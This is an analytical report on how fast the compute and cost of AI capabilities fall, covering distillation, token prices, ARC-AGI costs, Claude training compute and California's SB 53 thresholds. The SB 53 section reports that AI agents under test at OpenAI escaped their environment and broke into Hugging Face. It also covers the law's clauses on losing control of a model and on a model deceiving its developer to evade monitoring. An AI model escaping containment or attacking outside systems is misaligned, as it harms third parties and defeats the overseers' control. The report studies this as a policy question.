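The $14 figure for s1 leaves out almost everything that made the model possible. Alibaba paid for the main training of Qwen, and Google paid for Gemini. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3. Even V3 may have involved some unacknowledged distillation, since *DeepSeek-R1* discloses that V3's web training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

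A student model's ability may also depend on its teacher's. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) used a leading model to write physics problems for a smaller one. It notes that the teacher's grasp of physics limits what the student can learn from such problems, even with reinforcement learning. If every developer only distilled, progress at the frontier would presumably slow.

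The limit is not absolute, however. Microsoft trained Phi 4, a model with 14 billion parameters, largely on text written by other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi 4 and GPT-4o both score 53% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's figures. By the usual formula, Phi 4's training took about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

The objection is strongest against claims that distillation makes new capabilities cheap, but it matters less for a law meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability. After one developer has paid for the teacher, any number of others can train students from it, with or without permission. Each student can be below the threshold even if the teacher was far above it, unless the law adds the teacher's operations to the student's total.

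### Prices that fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year

The price of running models has fallen as well. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For models that matched GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 40 a year.

Much of this range comes from differences in how long prices were tracked. The figure of 900 appears to describe GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. The price of a million tokens at that level fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12, for Phi 4, that December, a 63-fold fall in seven months. That fall is based on only four models, and it becomes 900-fold only if the same pace continues for a full year. The figure of 9 matches an older level of performance on a programming test, for which the price fell 27-fold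 over 18 months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

Prices also fall fastest soon after a capability appears, when the only model that has it is large and expensive. Smaller models then catch up, and competitors with similar models force the price down further. The average rate of decline across the whole market is therefore much lower. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but these figures track market segments, not the price of reaching a fixed score.

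### Separating algorithms from chips and competition

A lower price per token can mislead, because reasoning models write many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price. Using prices from April 2024 to late 2025, they fitted this formula:

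log(price) = *a* + *b* × log(score / (1 − score)) + *c* × time

The number *c* gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main results cover only models that improved on every earlier one in either price or score. Each figure is the factor by which the price fell per year, with a 90% confidence interval in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without cheaper hardware |
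|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

The researchers used open-weight models to reduce the effect of competition on prices. Any hosting company can run these models, so their prices should already be close to cost, whereas the owner of a closed model can cut a large profit margin when a rival appears. The researchers then adjusted for hardware, which became about 30% cheaper each year. For GPQA Diamond, this reduces the yearly factor from 4.6 to 3.2 (4.6 × 0.7). They attribute the remaining factor of about 3 a year to more efficient algorithms.

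That factor covers everything except competition and cheaper hardware, so it may include gains from shorter number formats and from software that uses the chips better, which lower the price per operation rather than the number of operations. The result also depends on looking only at the best models. Across all open-weight models, the price for a fixed GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware costs fell.

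These rates are far below Epoch AI's fastest ones. *The Price of Progress* counts the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leaves out the steep price cuts of 2023 and covers almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Like Epoch AI, it finds that prices fall faster at higher levels of performance, with drops of 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

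Recent models fit the pattern of rapid price falls near the frontier. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship from two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. Its tokens cost a fifth as much, so it apparently also used somewhat fewer of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports performance on par with DeepSeek-V4-Pro before the final stages of training, with 8 to 16 billion parameters in use per token instead of 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data.

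Customers often spend the savings on better answers. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a benchmark on a typical new model stayed the same or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### ARC-AGI from $4,560 to two cents

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test in which an early version of OpenAI's o3 tried each puzzle either 6 or 1,024 times. Later scores come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

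| Model | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | About $12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The cost of scoring nearly 90% fell about 230,000-fold in 19 months. That figure exaggerates the progress, because o3-preview reached 87.5% by brute force, using 172 times as much computation as the cheaper o3 run to gain 12 percentage points. Compared with that cheaper run, the cost still fell 1,300-fold, or nearly 90-fold a year, and DeepSeek's model scored 13 points higher. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

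The starting price is an estimate, since OpenAI never sold this version of o3. The cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens for 100 puzzles. ARC Prize now prices those tokens at $80 per million, the rate for a later model, o3-pro. Its 2025 comparison of reasoning models lists the same run at $200 per puzzle because it used the earlier, much higher rate for o1-pro.

Models with the same score may also differ in capability. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on most of the public practice puzzles, and The Decoder later reported that AI companies were tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic. But DeepSeek's model also scored 61.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at $0.04 per puzzle. ARC Prize had expected o3 to score under 30% on that test, even with a lot of computation. Tuning to the older puzzles therefore cannot explain all of the progress.

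ARC Prize also runs an ARC-AGI-2 competition with tight hardware limits. The top score in 2025 was 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By December 2026, Frieder had reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard by running an open model of 176 billion parameters for twelve hours on four small L4 chips (*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, 2026).

That model would take up 352 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, but the four chips have only 96 gigabytes combined. Frieder removed some of the model's experts and stored the rest in 3 bits per number, which brings its size below about 66 gigabytes. Distillation then helped the compressed model recover its performance. In a case like this, the teacher can be the uncompressed model.

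New capabilities still start out expensive. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard setup, and 99.9% for $19,000 with a setup that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. Within about three months, Frieder's system scored 75.56% in nine hours on a single graphics card. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the systems were tested on different sets of games and Frieder built his specifically for the competition.

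### A chip built only for inference

Some of the fall in price comes from hardware. A few companies make chips only for running finished models, as Google did with its first TPU. To generate one token, a chip must read every parameter in use from memory. Llama 3.3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes when its parameters are stored as 8-bit numbers, and an H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one H100 could generate at most 48 tokens per second for a single user.

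The American company Groq instead keeps the parameters in memory on the chip, which can deliver up to 80 terabytes per second. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so this model needs at least 300 chips. In December 2024, independent testers measured 276 tokens per second for Llama 3.3 70B on Groq's service.

Groq charged $0.59 per million tokens read and $0.79 per million written, which averages $0.64 when three tokens are read for each one written. Epoch AI's price for the similar Llama 3.1 70B is $0.72, so Groq's chip made answers only slightly cheaper, though much faster. Ordinary graphics chips stay competitive on price because they can serve many users each time they read the model's parameters. Groq's speed matters most for models that generate long reasoning before answering, since users might otherwise wait minutes for an answer.

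### Trading training for inference

The clearest published measurement of the trade-off between training and inference compute comes from the board game Hex. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

Heavy use can cancel the compute saved in training. If a language model followed the same rate, a developer who cut its training from 10^25 to 10^24 operations would need 15 times as many operations per answer. With 50 billion parameters in use, a 1,000-token answer takes 10^14 operations, so the increase adds 1.4 × 10^15. Total compute would stay lower until the model had given about 6 billion answers, which a service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach in less than a week.

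Hex, like chess and Go, is a favourable case, but even there more training can reduce search only until the program plays without any. For language models, extra attempts help most when a computer can check the answers. Otherwise the model may produce a correct answer but fail to select it.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a more realistic example. The Flash model took about a quarter as much training compute as Pro, and it matches Pro on reasoning tests if it can think for longer. Each Flash token takes about a quarter as many operations, so Flash can write nearly four times as much with the same amount of computation. But it remains behind on the hardest tasks for AI agents and on tests of knowledge, because thinking for longer cannot supply facts the model never learned.

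DeepSeek also reduced the compute needed for long reasoning. With a million tokens of text in context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and Flash needs only 10%. Such improvements shift the balance further towards inference.

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that training compute determines what a model can do. Ansari says this is false at the frontier and finds that the European threshold and the former American one both leave out inference compute. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 46% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort, 56% at high effort and 61.4% at maximum effort, with the same training compute in each case.

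Governments could instead place duties on the companies that run models. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But none would be adequate against a well-equipped state that runs the model itself.

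## Claude models trained below 10^26 operations in 2026

California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model". In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less compute than that to train. Some of these models took considerably less, and some had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

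McCandlish, who oversees safe scaling at Anthropic, wrote on 4 December that most Claude models trained in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

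AI companies usually keep these totals secret, and McCandlish concedes that publishing them is a competitive disadvantage. He supports lowering the threshold to 10^25, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He therefore had little reason to understate the totals to avoid regulation, though a company benefits from looking more efficient than its rivals. He gave no figure for any particular model.

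Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024. A Claude model trained below 10^26 operations used at most about 2.6 times as much computation, yet the leading models of 2026 are far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that difference must come from something other than the size of the training run, such as better methods, better data, distillation or more computation at inference.

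### What Anthropic counted

Under California's SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Anthropic's figure also includes training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a later clarification by McCandlish.

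Reinforcement learning compute can still be counted in different ways, because a model has to write answers before it can learn from them. By the usual rule, writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes 6. If the model learns from every answer, counting the writing adds a third to the stage's total. If it learns from only one answer in ten, the writing takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 spent on learning, so leaving it out would omit more than three quarters of the stage's compute.

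It also matters whether Anthropic counted the training of successive versions together. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep training the same base model and release stronger versions along the way. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and releases it, then trains it twice more with 3 × 10^25 each time, releasing the result after each round. California's rule counts the cumulative total, so the three versions come to 6, 9 and 12 × 10^25, and the third is above the 10^26 threshold. If the company counted only the training it added for each release, all three would be below it.

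Distillation could also keep some compute out of a model's total. Nesov suggests Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5, another Anthropic model that he thinks took more compute to train.

### How outsiders overestimated the total

Outsiders can estimate unpublished training totals from prices. They subtract an assumed profit margin from the price per token to estimate what a token costs to generate. They use that cost, with the speed and price of the chips, to estimate how many parameters the model uses per token. An assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters then gives the amount of training text, and the usual formula gives the number of operations.

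Nesov had estimated Anthropic's Opus 4 models this way and revised his guesses after the disclosure. The last two rows follow from his figures.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

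The estimated number of operations grows with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model needs more operations per token and, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, more tokens. Reducing the parameters by 31% cuts the estimate roughly in half, and halving the ratio halves it again.

Nesov also now guesses that Anthropic trained in 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100 chips instead of 50,000. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, that many H100s would take 85 days to perform 7.3 × 10^25 operations, which is a plausible length for a training run.

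Nesov chose the revised guess to fit McCandlish's claim, so it is not independent evidence for that claim. But it shows that outsiders can easily place a model on the wrong side of the American threshold. A regulator would therefore need the developer's own figures.

### Larger runs at the same companies

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is compatible with McCandlish's statement, which was about most of one company's releases rather than the largest runs anywhere. A company that releases several models a year can train one above the threshold and still have most of its releases below it.

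Nesov reads the statement this way and thinks that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, are above 10^26 operations, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. He uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose main training Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. Estimates near 10^27 may therefore be right for the largest training runs of the next generation but too high for most models people use now.

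Anthropic could have trained larger models. Running at half their top 16-bit speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about three months. The run would cost about $170 million at DeepSeek-V3's price per operation. But a smaller model is cheaper to run, which matters to a company with many customers.

Developers also differ in how much they get from the same compute. Magic, a company much smaller than Anthropic, reports in *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as it stood before its final training stages, with about one-fiftieth of the operations. Magic's run used roughly 2 × 10^23 operations and cost about $500,000. A run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, achieved a lower loss than any openly available base model.

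The size of the saving depends on the model and the text used for comparison:

| How many times more compute the other model used | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 | 35 | 15 |

All of these comparisons measure how well a model predicts text. The contest to retrain GPT-2 showed that a developer can improve this score much faster than general ability. But if a company trained even ten times more efficiently than a competitor, it could match the competitor's run of 5 × 10^26 operations with 5 × 10^25, and only the competitor's model would be above the American threshold. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he has no access to their figures.

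Recent data from OpenAI fit the claim that methods are improving quickly. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since February 2026. Either larger runs or better algorithms could have caused this sevenfold acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks greater compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

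Anthropic published its own loss curve on the day of McCandlish's post. Its chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learns to write code and solve science problems. The curves therefore leave out gains from reinforcement learning, one of the main ways a model can improve without a larger main run.

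### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state said this incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned of the incident because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

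According to 凤凰网, McCandlish thinks the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on 10^26 alone. The threshold could have had this effect, because a developer must report incidents "pertaining to its frontier models" (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and a model below 10^26 is not a frontier model. If OpenAI's models were below 10^26, the company had no duty to report the break-in, however serious it was, but OpenAI has not published the models' training compute. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents.

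The law's definition of an incident was probably enough to exclude the break-in anyway. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters without permission, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
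- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that qualifying conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The agents' conduct resembled both. But a break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would not meet any of the first three definitions. The fourth requires no injury, but it applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

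OpenAI's proposals also concern the definition. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It also wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. These changes would address a break-in during testing without changing the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI may prefer them partly because a lower threshold could bring more of its models under the law.

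The state took a similar approach in its November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces the report's main recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to develop its own successors. The main recommendations do not include lowering the compute threshold, although standards for all companies would make it less important.

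The evidence suggests that the definition of an incident excluded the break-in, and that the compute threshold may also have excluded it. If California had lowered the threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else, OpenAI would probably still have had no duty to report the break-in. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats which companies to cover and how to handle incident reports as separate decisions.

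### Covered companies with uncovered models

McCandlish's disclosure is much stronger evidence of under-coverage than the break-in, but SB 53 could still cover Anthropic in part, because some of the law's duties apply to a whole company once it has a frontier model. For example, if Fable was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic must publish a safety framework, because its revenue also exceeds the law's $500 million threshold. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally.

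Other duties apply only to models above the threshold, so Anthropic would not have to make the law's disclosures before releasing a Claude model below it, or report safety incidents involving that model. A company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would also be exempt from the duties that apply to companies, however capable its models were.

European law may still cover the same models, because its threshold is 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects that the same threshold in the United States would cover more Claude models. His disclosure is therefore good evidence that 10^26 is too high to identify the leading models of 2026, but not that every compute threshold would miss them.

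International agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips may face a harder problem, because a secret project can be smaller if a frontier model needs less compute than expected. backslashN discusses the Plan A proposal, which would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Another commenter concludes that if frontier models need less compute, a pause in AI development could not last as long.

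Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods discovered since then make training three times as efficient, a new model at the same level would still take 10^26. A secret project would need about 10,000 GB300 chips to train it in three months. If better methods cut the requirement to 10^25 operations, 1,000 chips would be enough.

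## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the seven cases with published figures, the cost of a capability fell by factors from 11 to about 500,000. The table gives one example from each case. The yearly factor is the steady rate that would produce the same fall.

| Case | Capability held fixed | Cost before | Cost after | Factor | Period | Factor per year | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
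| Graphics chips | Recognising faces and bodies as well as Google's network | $1 million of hardware | $20,000 | 50 | 2011–2013 | 7 | Price per operation |
| Shorter numbers and matrix units | Nearly the same prediction loss | 1 unit of chip time | About 1/16 | 16 | 2017–2026 | 1.4 | Price per operation |
| Chess programs | Kasparov's level | 40 billion positions per move | 80,000 | 500,000 | 1997–2016 | 2.0 | Operations needed, during play |
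| Training algorithms | AlexNet's accuracy | 5 × 10^17 operations | 10^16 | 44 | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Operations needed |
| Retraining GPT-2 | GPT-2's CORE score | $43,000 | $73 | 590 | 2019–2026 | 2.5 | Both |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B's test scores | $61 million | $5.6 million | 11 | July–December 2024 | – | Operations needed |
| Running a model | At least 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 | $26 per puzzle | $0.02 | 1,300 | December 2024–July 2026 | 90 | Both, during inference |
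| Claude models | No fixed level | – | Under 10^26 operations for most | – | 2026 | – | Probably operations needed |

The figure for shorter number formats is the eightfold speed-up from 32 to 16 bits on Nvidia's V100 multiplied by the net gain of a little over two from 16 to 4 bits. A yearly factor would mean little for DeepSeek-V3, because only five months separate it from Meta's model and Meta had put stable training ahead of efficiency. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to make a comparison for Claude.

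### Rates over short and long periods

In the cases that span seven years or more, costs fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 a year. The faster rates, factors of 7 and 90 a year, come from periods of two years or less that each began with an expensive first demonstration. Google's cluster was in theory about 40 times as fast as the three machines that replaced it, and OpenAI's o3-preview used 335,000 tokens per puzzle even in its cheaper run. Later developers could remove this waste only once, so a rate measured just after a first demonstration is a poor predictor of the rate over the next decade.

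Language-model training may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain from 2017 to 2023, or almost fourfold a year, but their estimate depends on extrapolating to LSTMs far larger than any they trained.

### Jumps and small steps

Most of the improvements came in many steps. In the contest to train the small GPT-2, it took 77 records to make training 31 times as fast, an average gain of under 5% per record. Chess programs improved in a similar way. Even the switch to graphics chips, which looks like a single jump, needed faster connections between machines and a rewritten matrix multiplication.

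Large language models fit this pattern less well, because two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute, account for most of the estimated gain.

Because the transformer's advantage grows as training runs get larger, a single advance can also look like steady progress. A smooth trend in efficiency is therefore weak evidence that researchers are making discoveries at a steady pace.

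### From first demonstration to wide use

Graphics chips took about three years to go from the Stanford study of 2009 to AlexNet's victory, after which almost all of computer vision adopted neural networks. Training in 8 bits took about as long to go from a study of 8-bit formats in June 2022 to being Nvidia's standard of comparison by September 2025. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists that study among the published methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

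The delay between a method's publication and its use can be much shorter or longer. DeepSeek published its design for small experts in January 2024 and used it in V3 that December. V3 also used warp specialization, a method published in 2014 for giving different jobs to different groups of threads on a chip. Methods that run on existing chips can spread as soon as someone shares the code, but a new number format is of limited use until customers have chips that support it.

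The direction of these changes was often foreseeable, but their size was harder to predict. It was clear in advance that numbers half as long would take half the memory. In 1999 Deep Blue's designer suggested that a desktop computer with one new chess chip might beat the world champion, and seven years later a program beat the champion without the chip. But small tests of the transformer showed an 8-fold gain, while extrapolating to large runs gives a gain of more than 1,000-fold.

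Forecasters have a poor record with new technology in general. Most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 did not appear on the consulting firm Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies early in their adoption, according to an analysis described in doc.surf's *gartner hype cycle*.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so the best-funded developers can go further. Both effects come from the same upward shift in the curve of performance against spending.

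Cheaper training helped the company Mosaic catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3, but not with its successor, GPT-4. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2023 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

A small company can take longer and longer to catch up with a leader whose spending grows, even if both benefit equally from each improvement. Suppose the cost of any capability falls 2.5-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2, and that the leader spends $100 million on a training run while the small company spends $1 million. The small company reaches the leader's present level after about five years, because 2.5^5 is about 100. If the leader also doubles its spending every two years, its run ten years from now will cost $3.2 billion, and the small company will need almost nine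 more years to match it for $1 million.

The access effect is clearest where a capability became affordable for one person, as with AlexNet's graphics cards, chess on a phone and the retraining of GPT-2. KataGo and Kimi K3 show the performance effect, because their developers used more efficient methods to build stronger programs rather than to cut spending.

Pilz and colleagues note that a performance ceiling weakens the leaders' advantage. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves results. Chess has a similar ceiling if the goal is only to beat people. In direct competition, such as between two chess programs or two trading firms, even a small lead can remain valuable.

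Their basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. But large companies have better access to new chips and keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail but published almost nothing about GPT-4's. Gundlach and colleagues add that gains that grow with scale have helped developers with more compute the most. Still, the results of Magic, a much smaller company, suggest that larger companies are not always more efficient.

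Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at the companies that spend most, and later spread to others. Governments and companies could use the time in between to prepare defences. Specialised models may not follow this order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

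### Expected switches that have stalled

All eight cases are successes, so they cannot show how often a promising idea leads to large savings. Neuromorphic chips, for example, have not produced large savings for mainstream AI. These chips imitate the brain in two ways: their artificial neurons send short pulses, or spikes, only when there is something to signal, and their memory sits next to the circuits that calculate. Since most neurons are inactive at any moment, the chips can use very little power.

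Engineers have built large neuromorphic systems, such as Intel's Hala Point, which was installed in 2024 and has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that no neuromorphic chip can run a leading language model. SpikeGPT, an early language model built entirely from spiking neurons, has at most 216 million parameters. Its developers reported about a fivefold energy saving, which would fall short of a substrate switch even if it carried over to large models.

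*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies immature software, the difficulty of training spiking networks and a shortage of tasks that suit them as obstacles. Developers still train most of these networks on ordinary hardware before moving them to a neuromorphic chip.

The market for neuromorphic sensing and computing is tiny. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites an estimate of $28 million for 2024, whereas the five largest technology companies together spent more than $400 billion on data centres in 2025. In *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, Muir and Sheik (2025) acknowledge "several false starts" but now expect widespread adoption.

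Optical processors multiply numbers by passing light through adjustable components. Researchers used one to recognise spoken vowels in 2017, but several physical problems have kept such chips out of large-scale AI:

- **Precision.** At high speed, noise makes it hard to exceed 4 to 5 bits, according to *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025). Nvidia now trains models mostly in 4 bits, but its digital chips add up the products in longer numbers, whereas noise in an optical chip also affects the sum.
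- **Conversion.** Turning digital numbers into light and back takes most of the energy and chip area.
- **Size.** Optical processors typically take up about 100 times the area of comparable analogue electrical circuits. *Approaching physical limits of latent dimensionality in optical computing* (2026) demonstrates a much denser design, so this problem may be easier to solve than the others.
- **Memory.** No practical optical memory exists, so the chip still has to fetch a model's parameters from electronic memory.

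Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it. Even if multiplication took no energy, this would save little when a model generates text for one user. Training reuses each fetched number many more times, so more efficient multiplication would help more there, but training also needs greater precision.

Patel and Singh find that companies working on optical computing have mostly turned to using light to connect ordinary chips. One of them, Lightmatter, had raised $850 million by October 2025. Its paper *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) presents an optical processor but calls connecting millions of chips the problem to solve today. Other companies are still trying to compute with light. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (2026) announces an optical processor that performs part of a language model's calculations, but the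 demonstration is not evidence of a tenfold saving.

Even a conventional digital design can fail. Tesla developed its own training system, Dojo, but wound the project down in 2025. Elon Musk called Dojo's second generation an "evolutionary dead end", though reports in early 2026 suggested a partial revival. Google's TPUs show that a specialised chip can succeed, but graphics chips still account for about 80% of AI accelerator revenue.

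Graphics chips had an easier start than most of the chips meant to replace them. The video game market had already paid for their development, and the chips could run existing neural networks without a new theory of learning. A new kind of chip now has to beat products that improve almost every year and that programmers already know how to use.

There is no reliable figure for how often such hopes are fulfilled. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide adoption, according to doc.surf. Many technologies become common without a period of hype or disappointment, so the other four fifths are not necessarily failures. The estimate also covers technology in general, which makes it a poor guide to the chances of one kind of AI chip.

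### The compute needed to discover new algorithms

New chips require large investments, but many important algorithms came from small experiments. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the operations in the experiments reported in the original paper. The costs below are based on the 2024 price of 70 cents per 10^18 operations.

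| Innovation | Published | Operations in the experiments | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | $12 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | $28 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | $67 |
| Chinchilla's scaling rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | $74,000 |
| 8-bit training of language models | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^23 | $76,000 |
| DeepSeek's small experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | $83,000 |
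| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $270,000 |

The largest experiments in the catalogue used less than 4% of the compute set by the European threshold. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

Barnett then asked whether researchers could still have developed these innovations under a legal cap on compute. About half used no more operations than GPT-2's training run, and about half used hardware no faster than eight H100 chips. A cap on operations would block different work from a cap on hardware. For example, one method of spreading training across many chips used a negligible number of operations but ran on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

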